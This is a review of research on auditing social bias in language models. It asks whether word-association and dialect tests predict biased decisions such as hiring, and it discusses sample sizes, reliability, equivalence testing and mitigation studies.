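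All of this concerns differences between one model's answers, so it does not show that a company could use word scores to pick the fairest of several models. Among the eight models, the larger ones had stronger word associations but did not make more stereotypical decisions.

### Would the link hold in real use?

The biggest weakness is that GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, first pairing the words, then writing the profiles, then making the decision. Its own answer linking Julia with weddings was therefore already in the conversation when it chose a workshop leader. Language models continue the text they are given, so some of the correlation may come from consistency with that answer. Any such effect would be absent from a hospital's screening model, which would not have completed a word list first.

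Bai and colleagues deliberately combined the tasks, treating each prompt as something like an individual participant whose word score needs to be paired with that participant's decision. Pairing makes sense for people because both answers reflect a lasting individual, but separate conversations with GPT-4 involve the same model with different random choices. A test in one conversation could still predict decisions in others if the auditor averaged many runs for each stereotype, job or prompt. The auditor could also reverse the task order in a separate sample. If the correlation shrank sharply when the word list was absent from the conversation or came after the decision, the list was probably influencing the decision.

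The test and the decision also overlap in content. In some scenarios, the decision is almost another word pairing, because the model assigns the topics "wedding" and "management" to the same two names. Bai and colleagues matched the content deliberately because earlier studies had compared tests and decisions about quite different things, which could have hidden a relationship. They concede that the match may limit the test's ecological validity, but take the result as evidence that tests closer to a decision predict it better. That is plausible, although they didn't compare close and distant tests on the same decisions. If closer tests do predict better, that is also a reason to skip the word test and measure the decision itself.

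The test's designer also chooses whether the model compares people or judges them one at a time. GPT-4 was less biased when it gave a yes or no answer about one person than when it compared people. Averaged across the stereotypes, it approved favourable assignments 97% of the time for members of marginalised groups and 93% of the time for other people. But its decisions on unfavourable assignments still disadvantaged marginalised groups, whose members it approved for them 85% of the time, compared with 59% for other people.

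A hospital that assesses applicants one at a time should therefore not rely on a test that makes the model choose between a man and a woman. A forced choice can also exaggerate a small preference. A model that rates Julia very slightly better suited to one workshop may pick her every time it has to choose, even though it would approve both people if asked about each separately.

Single judgements still need a comparison group. Bai and colleagues mention that GPT-4 approved female students for science 91% of the time, slightly less than the 100% for humanities. An audit would compare the 91% with the approval rate for men in science, which was 18% according to the supplement's chart. GPT-4 approved men for humanities only 5% of the time, so something about this scenario apparently made it reject most men for both subjects, which the supplement does not explain.

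Bai and colleagues propose the word test as a first indicator of a problem and warn against comparing its scores directly with those from the human Implicit Association Test. In a small trial, they told GPT-4 to treat all groups equally, and its average word score fell from 0.40 to 0.24. They did not repeat the decisions with this instruction, so it is unknown whether the decisions would have improved. The drop in score is a reason for auditors to run any association test with the same standing instructions that the model will have in use.

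In the blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica finds the preprint's results unsurprising. She argues that training meant to remove bias mainly changes how a model responds to prompts like those in the training, so researchers can always find other prompts that bring out the associations. She adds that effect size depends on which prompts, models and training runs researchers sample, and that they have no agreed standard for choosing them. She suggests giving more weight to tasks that people are likely to carry out, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the model with the alternative, such as human reviewers working alone.

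### Dialect as the signal of a group

Names are a convenient signal of race or gender, but chatbot users often don't give one. They do always write in some dialect, and a matched-guise test uses it to signal the group while trying to keep the message the same. In the original version, which psychologists introduced in 1960, people heard the same passage in two accents and answered questions about the speakers.

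Hofmann and colleagues adapted this test to language models in 2024. They gave models tweets in African American English and counterparts in Standard American English, and asked about the writers' character, occupation and likely criminal sentence. Models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 associated the African American English tweets with more negative adjectives, less prestigious jobs and greater criminality, according to *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025).

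Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, explain the scoring. The researcher inserts a tweet into a sentence about what somebody says, follows it with "He is", and records the probability that the model gives to a trait as the next word. For pairs of tweets with the same meaning, the trait's score is

average over all pairs of log(probability after the African American English tweet / probability after the Standard American English tweet)

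If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the first tweet and 0.1% after the second, that pair would contribute log(2) = 0.69. A positive average means the model associates the trait more strongly with African American English. The calculation requires the model's word probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Barnhart and colleagues used this method to check whether preference training, which teaches a model to favour the answers people prefer, would remove the bias. The training barely changed the pattern in Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. In the occupation tests, almost every model linked less prestigious jobs strongly with African American English when the two sets of tweets had different meanings. But tweets that differ in meaning may also differ in topic, so that result could reflect dialect, topic or both.

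Pairs with the same meaning were supposed to solve this problem, but Harvey and colleagues found that many of the pairs Hofmann's team used differed in more than dialect. The dataset's creators had asked online workers to turn tweets into Standard American English, correcting punctuation, spelling out acronyms and removing emoticons. The workers also dropped contractions and swear words, which they had not been asked to do. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained a greater number of common swear words than the translation. Language models tend to respond more negatively to offensive text, so a model with no reaction to dialect could still have rated the original writers less favourably.

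The objection weakens the evidence that the models were responding to dialect. It does not show that they weren't, and Harvey and colleagues did not rerun the test with cleaner pairs. They suggest replacing the translations with ordinary tweets that are not in African American English and are probably just as informal. The pairs would then be closer in formality but would no longer share the same meaning. An auditor could instead write pairs that vary dialect, formality and swearing separately, and see which of the three changes the model's answers.

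Harvey and colleagues also question the criterion. They argue that asking a model to choose between life imprisonment and the death penalty for someone who wrote a tweet may reveal a stereotype, but is a poor guide to how a shopping assistant will treat its customers. Their own audit starts from a specific use. The auditor identifies the chatbot, collects questions its users would ask, rewrites them in several dialects and compares the quality of the answers. The audit tests for quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others.

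They tried this on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, using questions that Amazon had suggested or had reported from real shoppers. A rule-based program built on linguists' records of English dialects rewrote each question in five other dialects. The researchers then made the text progressively less formal by removing capital letters, removing punctuation and adding typing errors, which produced 720 prompts. They applied the same changes to every dialect, so formality could not explain the differences between dialects, although it could with the tweets.

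Rufus gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritised dialects, and typing errors made the differences worse. When asked "is this jacket machine washable?", it described the fabric and how to wash it, but when asked "this here jacket machine washable?", it offered links to other jackets. A list of adjectives probably would not have predicted this failure, because Rufus seems to have misunderstood the question, which can happen even if a model has no negative associations with the dialect's speakers.

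### Whether invented cases can stand in for real ones

Testing a model on real documents is realistic but hard to control. News reports about two politicians differ in topic, tone and facts as well as in the name. Invented sentences solve that problem, but a model might treat them differently from real ones. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested whether both kinds of text give the same results.

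Their framework measures how a model's classifications change when only the name of a politician, country or company changes. One invented sentence describes a policy plan whose funding claims fell apart when partners tried to verify them. The correct label is "not credible", whether the plan came from Sweden or Algeria. The calculation has three steps:

1. Give each label a value, with positive values for desirable labels, and average the values using the model's probabilities for the labels.
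2. Subtract the average result for all the names in that sentence, and divide by their standard deviation.
3. Average these standardised scores over all the sentences for the task.

A positive score means that the name itself pushes the model towards better labels than other names do.

To check whether invented sentences gave similar results to real text, the researchers took four collections of real text (news articles, tweets, financial text and fact-checked statements) and replaced the names with a placeholder. They then generated sentences for the same tasks and scored the same names on both. For two versions of Llama 3 70B in three languages, the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.74 to 0.98. The lowest was for fact-checked statements in English, using the version trained to follow instructions, which is the kind most organisations would deploy.

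This is good evidence that invented sentences can show which names a model favours in a classification task. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the invented sentences and also rewrote real ones to remove clues about gender, place and specific policies. This editing may have made the two sets more alike. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the gaps are the same size in both sets. If every gap in the real text were half as large as in the invented text, the correlation could still be perfect. A hospital that wants to know whether its decision gap is 1 point or 2 would need to compare the sizes of the gaps.

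The main audit used 16 open models, 12 tasks, three languages and four prompt formats, and produced about 1.9 billion data points. The models tended to favour left-wing over right-wing politicians and Western countries over poorer ones, but the results also depended on the task. Israel had an average score of 0.149 on three tasks but −0.427 when models had to detect breaches of international law. Financial companies scored above average for the quality of their products and below average when models looked for regulatory violations, so a single score for "bias towards financial companies" would have hidden both results.

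Elbouanani and colleagues studied short sentences and fixed labels, so their validation does not extend to long applications or written advice. A hospital's auditor could still use the design by measuring the decision gap on a few hundred real applications, stripped of identifying details, and on a larger number of invented ones. If the gaps agreed for several kinds of nursing job, the auditor could reasonably use invented applications instead of real ones in further tests of that model and prompt.

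### Choosing which decisions deserve a test

The first two steps of the procedure are harder to apply to an AI agent that books appointments, shops and sends messages on a person's behalf. The agent makes too many small choices for an auditor to define a criterion for each. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for biased choices across everyday life and then asked members of the public which ones most needed review.

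The researchers took activities from the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their days, and had GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each one with two reasonable options, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then made the choice in the role of 20 invented people from each group, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. They measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest group rates of choosing an option.

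With small groups, that measure can be large by chance alone. If all six racial groups had a true rate of 50%, samples of 20 from each would still produce an average difference of about 28 percentage points between the highest and lowest. With three gender groups, it would be about 19 points. Alexander and colleagues used a significance test that accounts for this, but an auditor should not compare the raw differences for race and gender directly.

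The search found 506 cases across all 17 of the survey's areas of life. In one, only 25% of very conservative characters completed the census online, while every character in the other political groups did. When the researchers repeated 306 cases with Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, the order of the groups was the same in more than 90% of them. The total is not a measure of how common such bias is, because the researchers dropped scenarios with small early differences, let GPT-5.4 try again up to three times, and did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts. This approach is sensible for finding problems, which was their aim.

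Next, 500 American adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases. Individuals agreed on a given pair only 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, but some cases stood out in the combined votes. People gave priority to decisions with higher stakes and to cases in which every member of a group made the same choice. The size of the difference between groups predicted priority only for political ideology, with a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender identity.

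An auditor who ranks problems only by the size of the gap may therefore neglect the ones the public considers most important. Relying on public opinion instead is also risky. Participants sometimes dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed. One, for example, accepted that women would be more likely than men to set off an alarm when a stranger came to the door. Participants also gave cases about gender identity the lowest priority overall, including some in which every non-binary character made the same choice. Alexander and colleagues recommend using the rankings to guide further investigation, recording dissenting views and involving the communities that the cases portray.

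The researchers also told each agent which group its character belonged to, whereas a real assistant might infer a user's background from a name, a dialect or past messages, or might not infer it at all. To use one of these cases as a criterion, an auditor would have to give a real assistant realistic user histories and check whether its choices still differed. For example, the agents playing Native American characters tended to prefer informal channels, such as texting a childcare provider instead of using an online portal. If an assistant did this for real users, they might have fewer written records to support a complaint or a refund. The auditor could count how often each group's users received a written confirmation, and then look for a test that predicts the difference.

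## Checking whether association scores predict model behaviour

An auditor who has an association score and a decision gap for each of many cases can correlate the two to see how well the scores predict the gaps. Reported correlations range from strongly positive to clearly negative. Much of this disagreement comes from what researchers counted as a case, how many cases they had and how noisily they measured each one.

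### Which cases to compare, and how many

The right unit of analysis depends on the audit's question:

- **Models**, if a company wants to pick the fairest of several.
- **Prompts or jobs**, if a hospital has already chosen a model and wants to know which of its job advertisements need a closer look.
- **Name pairs**, if the auditor wants to know which applicants the model treats differently.

A result for one kind of unit, such as advertisements, may not hold for another, such as models. Suppose that in every model, the advertisements with the strongest gender associations have the largest decision gaps, but the developers whose models have the strongest associations did the most safety training on hiring. If that training reduced the gaps, the correlation could be positive across advertisements and negative across models.

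Extra responses from each unit do not make up for a shortage of units. If the true correlation is 0.5 and both measurements are perfect, an auditor needs about 29 units for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Few auditors can find 29 independent language models, but a large hospital may well have 29 job advertisements to use as units.

### What noise does to a correlation

Measurement error usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is, which statisticians call attenuation. On average,

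observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

If the true correlation is 0.5, the test's reliability is 0.6 and the criterion's reliability is 0.3, the auditor would observe a correlation of about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.3) = 0.21. Detecting a correlation that small takes about 170 units, compared with 29 for a correlation of 0.5.

A criterion reliability of 0.3 is not unusually bad. The reliability of a measured gap is

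variance of the true gaps / (variance of the true gaps + squared standard error)

Suppose the hospital's true gaps have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point across advertisements, and the model treats the man and the woman differently in 5% of pairs. With 214 pairs per advertisement, the reliability is 0.3. It rises to 0.5 with 500 pairs and 0.8 with 2,000.

The auditor will not know the true variance, but can estimate the reliability by splitting each advertisement's pairs into two random halves and correlating the two sets of gaps. If the halves correlate at r, the reliability of the full set is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.18 gives a reliability of 0.31.

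Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the attenuation formula estimates the true correlation, but it also widens the confidence interval. With 20 advertisements, an observed correlation of 0.21 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.60. The correction changes this to −0.60 to 1.41, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The corrected correlation also applies only to a perfectly reliable test. If the true correlation is 0.5, scores from the auditor's existing test, which has a reliability of 0.6, would correlate with the hospital's true gaps at 0.5 × √0.6 = 0.39.

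The formula assumes that the errors in the test and the criterion are unrelated. If a study measures both in one conversation, as Bai and colleagues' did, the errors may be related and the observed correlation too high.

### Showing that a gap is too small to matter

If a decision gap is not statistically significant, the model may treat the groups alike, or the audit may have been too small to detect a difference. An equivalence test can distinguish these possibilities. Before seeing the results, the auditor chooses a margin within which a gap would be too small to matter, such as 1 percentage point in either direction. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a gap of +1 point or more and a gap of −1 point or less. A model passes both at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for its gap lies entirely within the margin.

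Suppose the hospital finds a gap of 0.3 points. With 2,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.5 and the 90% interval runs from −0.5 to 1.1, so the gap is not significant, but the true gap could still be too large for the model to pass. With the same gap and 8,000 pairs, the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.7 and the model passes.

### Early studies of word vectors and BERT

Before 2020, many researchers tried to make word vectors less biased and used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) to measure their success. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) knew of no study confirming that a lower WEAT score made applications less biased. They tested this in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* by training vectors with Word2Vec and fastText.

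They then made the vectors more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text that fitted or broke a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", or by pushing the vectors of chosen words together or apart after training. They built each set of vectors into a system for resolving pronouns or detecting hate speech. They compared each system's precision (the share of its positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds) across groups.

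Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of systems and found no relationship between WEAT scores and model bias that held in every setting. In pronoun resolution, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with bias for Word2Vec, but none for fastText. In English hate speech detection, higher WEAT scores went with larger recall gaps when the researchers moved the vectors, but with smaller gaps when they changed the training text. The two trends cancelled out in the combined results. For Spanish tweets about women and migrants, they found no overall positive correlation. They still recommend the WEAT for describing bias in human text, but not for measuring bias in models.

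In *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared two association measures with four measures of toxicity and sentiment across 19 language models from the period of BERT and GPT-2. The 24 correlations, calculated separately for gender, race and religion, ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only a few were significantly positive. For each measure, they used the variance of the scores across groups, which ignores the direction of the bias. A model that favoured women would therefore score the same as one that favoured men equally strongly.

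In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) compared association measures with gender gaps in how models predicted people's occupations from their biographies. One variant of the WEAT correlated strongly with the gaps, and other measures correlated less strongly. But they had only five models, and with so few, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

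They also found a serious reliability problem. They put occupations into bland sentences, represented each whole sentence as one vector, and computed association scores for 20 random sets of occupations. Scores from "There is the ..." had a slight negative correlation with scores from "The ... is there." If rearranging the same words changes which occupations look most biased, this unreliability alone could weaken the measured correlation with behaviour enough to hide a real relationship.

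### Did the tests and criteria measure the same bias?

One of the WEATs in the 2020 study contrasted mathematics with the arts, while the pronoun task concerned occupations such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that such mismatches explained the weak correlations. They repeated the comparison with 45 sets of word vectors, drawing the WEAT words from the data used to measure each criterion.

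| Words in the WEAT | Correlation with bias in pronoun resolution | Correlation with bias in hate speech detection |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Words from the criterion's own data | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.23 to 0.33 |

For pronouns, matching the words raised the correlation from almost none to very strong, which is good evidence that a poor choice of words can hide a relationship. But the researchers had created much of the variation in bias themselves by altering the training text or the vectors, using expanded versions of the same word lists. The correlation therefore shows that these alterations change both measurements. It is weaker evidence that the WEAT could rank unaltered vectors. Some bias also remained at a WEAT score of zero, where the systems' overall accuracy measure was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on ones that reversed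 the stereotype.

Matching the words did not help much with hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the system has to use more than the word's associations. Resolving a pronoun is more like the WEAT, since the system has to link "he" or "she" with an occupation. A hospital's screening decision, which depends on a whole application, is probably closer to the hate speech task.

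Cao and colleagues had already tried a similar correction with language models. They replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words in one association measure with toxic and non-toxic words from one of the criterion datasets. The average of its nine correlations with measures of toxicity rose from 0.11 to 0.39. The highest, for gender and the toxicity of generated text, rose from 0.21 to 0.91, although many of the others were still not significant.

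How well an internal measure predicts bias also depends on the text used to compute it. *Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) studied versions of a model that predicts occupations from biographies. Its internal measure was how easily a second program could extract a person's gender from the model's vectors. This measure explained 57% of the variation in bias when computed on the same biographies used to measure that bias, but 2.5% when computed on a set of sentences about pronouns.

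They also found that the make-up of the criterion's test data can reverse a result. In the original biographies, the precision gap favoured women more in occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.71. When they balanced the data so that every occupation had equal numbers of women and men, the correlation became −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the balancing method. Precision depends partly on how common an occupation is in each group. If most of the nurses in the test data are women, a model that labels a woman a nurse is more likely to be right for that reason alone. An auditor who compares association scores with a precision gap should therefore check whether balancing the test data changes the answer.

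### Do short tests predict longer, realistic output?

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) compares a short gender test with three longer tasks covering the same 40 occupations. In the short test, the model receives a phrase such as "accountant is", and the researchers add up the probabilities of male and female words that could come next. In the longer tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an accountant who uses an AI product, or a paragraph for someone learning English.

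For each task, the researchers measured how far the output was from an even gender split, whether it leaned male overall, and how well it matched occupational stereotypes. The nine rank correlations between the short test and the longer tasks ranged from −0.39 to 0.57, with an average of 0.12. The male lean in the short test, for example, correlated at 0.57 with the lean in bedtime stories but at −0.39 with the lean in English lessons.

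These correlations rest on only seven models, because GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the word probabilities that the short test requires. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant. In nine comparisons, Lum and colleagues also report, the model with the least bias on the short test was never the least biased on the corresponding longer task. Picking models at random would produce the same result about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent. The study therefore gives no reason to trust the short test, but it cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

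The longer tasks did not predict one another either. Their average correlations, this time with all nine models included, were between 0.04 and 0.18. A publisher of children's stories should therefore not assume that a realistic test of English lessons will show which model writes the least stereotyped stories.

Even a bias measure taken from the task itself can fail to predict who gets an opportunity. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) had ten open models assess résumés for four jobs and grade essays by native and non-native English speakers. They then simulated selecting the highest-scoring candidates for a limited number of places. All their bias measures used the models' scores for the candidates, and none was an association test.

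| Bias measure | Correlation with the selection gap, résumés | Correlation with the selection gap, essays |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average scores | 0.13 | 0.89 |
| Earth mover's distance between the groups' scores | −0.09 | 0.86 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' scores | −0.19 | 0.79 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Average scores can mislead because selection depends on which candidate scores higher. Suppose four men score 8, 8, 8 and 0, and four women all score 6. Both groups average 6, but if a hospital repeatedly compares one random man with one random woman and picks the higher scorer, it will pick the man three times out of four. The résumé scores in the experiment were skewed and had extreme values, which may be why the average predicted selection much worse for résumés than for essays.

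The rank-biserial correlation is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the member of one group higher, minus the share in which it ranks the member of the other group higher. In the example, it is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. When the model chooses between one man and one woman for one place, the correlation equals the difference in selection rates. It therefore predicts that difference well mainly because it measures nearly the same thing.

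An auditor studying a competitive process should use selections, not average scores, as the criterion. For instance, *FAIRE* found small differences in GPT-4o's average résumé scores, but these do not show which applicants would have got interviews.

### The Chilean surname study

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) made a more direct comparison using more recent models. Surnames in Santiago, Chile, carry information about social class. The study used ten surnames linked with the elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames were a control, since models might react to elite surnames only because they are unusual. Eight models each answered 1,032 prompts.

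In the association test, a model saw only a surname and had to divide 100 probability points among universities of different prestige, or among types of secondary school. The association gap is the number of points the model gave to high-status outcomes for elite surnames, minus the number it gave to those outcomes for common surnames.

The decision test used 192 invented profiles for university admission, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each model scored every profile with an elite surname, a common surname and no name, while the evidence stayed the same. The equivalence margin, chosen in advance, was ±0.10 standard deviations of the scores.

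| Model | Association gap (points) | Decision gap (score points) | Decision gap (standard deviations) | Passed the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 | Yes |
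| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

Every model gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare ones, and this association gap was statistically significant in all of them except GPT-5.4 Nano. But most of the decision gaps were close to zero. The only significant one was in Llama 4 Maverick, which favoured elite surnames in its decisions but had one of the weakest associations.

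The study is strong evidence that a high association score does not imply unfair decisions. Gemini had an association gap of 62 points, yet it scored people with elite and common surnames almost identically. An auditor who relied on the association test would have wrongly flagged Gemini and probably overlooked Llama.

However, the ±0.10 margin is less strict than it sounds. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 10% of candidates with common surnames score high enough for an interview. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations would raise that figure to 11.9% for otherwise identical candidates with elite surnames. The largest gap among the five models that passed, 0.031, would raise it to 10.6%.

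The evidence about the correlation itself is much weaker. Association gaps and decision gaps had a correlation of 0.201 across the eight models, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a fairly strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Abdullah X acknowledges that the estimate is imprecise.

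Testing more models might not have helped, because the decision gaps varied so little between models. The variance of the eight measured gaps is 0.47, while the paper's confidence intervals imply an average error variance of about 1.35, most of it from GPT-5.4 Nano. Measurement error alone could therefore account for all the differences between models, and the estimated reliability of the measured gaps is zero. With zero reliability, the attenuation formula gives an expected observed correlation of zero, even if the true correlation is perfect.

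The correlation also changes sign, to about −0.19, when the decision gaps are measured in standard deviations instead of score points. The standard deviation of the scores was about 28 points for GPT-5.4 Mini but only 1.5 for Llama, so Llama's gap of 0.146 points is larger relative to its usual range than GPT-5.4 Mini's gap of 1.365 points.

Abdullah X also matched each elite surname with a common one and compared the ten pairs within each of the eight models. Across these 80 cases, the correlation between measured scores and measured decision gaps was 0.065. If the cases were independent, the 95% interval would be −0.16 to 0.28, which would rule out a strong relationship between the two measurements. But cases from the same model are not independent, and noise in each surname pair's decision gap would weaken this correlation too.

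Two other results show how much the findings depend on the question asked. When the models could decline to guess someone's status from a surname, four of them always declined, including GPT-5.4 Mini, which had shown a gap of 41 points when it had to answer. Qwen scored profiles lower when they included any surname, which a comparison of elite and common surnames alone would not have shown. Compared with the same profiles without names, it took off 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones.

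The study's decisions were also unusually structured. Each profile listed four kinds of evidence, and the main instructions gave their weights, so a surname was unlikely to have much influence. Without the weights, there was still no significant difference between elite and common surnames after correction for multiple comparisons. But the study skipped the planned repeat runs and a version in English because spending had reached $7.10, above the preset limit of $6.75 for starting them.

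Researchers can test whether association scores detect unfair decisions only in a setting where some models or prompts produce large gaps and others do not. Salary estimates might work better than these profiles, since Keita and colleagues found gender gaps there that varied from model to model.

### Does lowering the score reduce the harm?

A developer who finds a strong association may try to remove it. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested whether this helps. They changed the associations in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, then fine-tuned it (trained it further on one task) to predict occupations from over 400,000 online biographies or to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia.

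Before any changes to the model, association scores predicted bias in the finished systems, with correlations of 0.43 across 28 occupations and 0.59 across terms for social groups. Removing gender information from the model's word vectors lowered the association scores but hardly changed the bias in predicting occupations. The system was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a biography that used "he" as from one that used "she".

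The fine-tuning data explained most of the original correlation. If few of the surgeons in the biographies are women, the system can learn the stereotype from that data, whatever associations it had before. The same stereotype is common in RoBERTa's pretraining text, so the association score and the later bias are correlated without one causing the other.

An auditor could have used RoBERTa's original scores to guess which occupations needed checking, because prediction doesn't require a causal link. But when the developer lowered the scores, this would not have fixed the problem. It would have made the scores useless as a warning and made the system look fairer than it was.

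Steed and colleagues also balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation in the fine-tuning data, but the pattern of bias stayed almost the same, with a correlation of 0.94 between the results before and after. They point out that balancing the counts does not change how the biographies describe men and women.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) is more encouraging about early intervention. Its method trains a model to be less biased on one or more tasks, then fine-tunes it for another task without further corrections. Experiments on hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronouns supported this approach. The results don't contradict those for RoBERTa, because this method changes how the model performs a task, while the RoBERTa experiment removed a pattern from the model's word vectors. Developers may have more success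 by training on fair decisions than by lowering an association score.

A correction may also affect different people from the ones it is meant to help. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary country where southerners use "northern" as an insult and northerners never use the word. A program that learns to detect negative comments there will associate "northern" with negativity. If a developer removes that association, the program will misread southerners' insults but work no better for northerners, whose comments don't contain the word.

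They then compared three association measures in 13 models with two measures of the gap between how well each model's word predictions matched men's answers and how well they matched women's. They concluded that the association measures were uncorrelated with the gap, but reported only the signs of the correlations. The scores they list for each model give correlations between −0.15 and 0.19 for five of the six comparisons. The sixth, between a version of the WEAT and one measure of the gap, is 0.61. That would be significant on its own but could be a coincidence among six comparisons, so the data are less clear than the paper's conclusion.

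The argument is also less relevant to hiring than to chatbots. Cabello and colleagues define fairness as a system working equally well for different groups of users. A change to the word "northern" does not benefit northerners as users, but it might benefit them as job applicants if an employer uses the model to assess applications containing that word. An auditor should therefore ask whether the people at risk use the system or are assessed by it.

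### Biases that form during use

An association test can only detect associations that a model already has. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, adapted a psychology experiment in which a decision-maker repeatedly assigns tasks to members of invented groups that don't differ in ability. The models developed biases about these groups anyway. They divided the tasks less fairly than human participants did, and newer and larger models did worse.

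In people, such biases can arise from too little exploration. Suppose a hospital's AI agent books temporary nurses from two agencies, and 80% of bookings from each go well. If the agent tries each agency once, there is a 32% chance that one booking goes well and the other badly. If it then always chooses the agency with the better record, it will never use the unlucky one again, because that agency's recorded success rate stays at zero and the other's can never fall that low.

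Wu and colleagues tried changing the models' inputs, the structure of the problem and the instructions. Most changes had limited effect, but explicitly rewarding exploration reliably made the assignments more equal. The models started with no stereotypes about the invented groups, so removing old stereotypes would not address the unequal assignments.

A model that assesses each application in a new conversation, with no record of earlier ones, should not develop a bias in this way, but an agent that remembers past results might. To check, an auditor would have to run the whole series of decisions many times with equally able groups, and should measure the inequality within each run before averaging. If the favoured group varies by chance from run to run, the average gap could be close to zero even though every run, including the one that a real hospital would get, was very unequal.

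## When settings and question format change the verdict

A score describes a model under particular conditions, such as whether it reasons before answering and which answers the test allows. Before reading an association score or a decision gap, the hospital's auditor should check several of these conditions:

| Condition | How a problem shows itself | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The score changes sharply when the model reasons before answering | Use the setting the hospital will use, and record it |
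| Refusals | Unusable answers are more common for one group or pairing | Report refusals separately from the score |
| Saturation | Nearly every model gives the same neutral answer | Avoid using the test to compare models |
| Answer format | Forced choices and free text lean in opposite directions | Test the format the hospital will use |
| Recognition | Results differ when the prompt looks like a bias test | Disguise the comparison |
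| Order | The first candidate listed does better | Rotate the order |
| Date | The same prompt gives a different pattern later | Repeat the audit when the model changes |

### Reasoning on and off

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether this changes scores on the LLM Word Association Test. They tested 15 stereotypes 50 times each with reasoning off and on. A score of 1 means the model's answers match the stereotype completely, and 0 means they don't lean either way.

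| Model | Mean score, reasoning off | Mean score, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| GPT-4.1 (off) and o3 (on) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude had the highest score of the four models with reasoning off and the second lowest with it on, so an auditor comparing them could reach opposite conclusions about Claude depending on the setting.

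Only the Claude and Gemini rows compare the same model under two settings. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so other differences in their training could explain the drop. For Llama, Apsel and Jones added "let's think step by step" to the prompt but kept an instruction to write only the answers. Llama had little chance to reason in writing, so its result is weak evidence that reasoning would not help.

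The effect of reasoning also varies between stereotypes, which the averages don't show, so an auditor cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. With reasoning on, Claude's gender-career score fell from 0.995 to 0.028, but its score for skin tone stayed at 0.998. Apsel and Jones suggest that "dark" and "light" have good and bad meanings unrelated to people, so the model may not treat the pairing as a stereotype. On age, o3 scored higher than GPT-4.1 (0.752 against 0.467), while Gemini's score fell from 0.868 to 0.104 even though its average barely changed.

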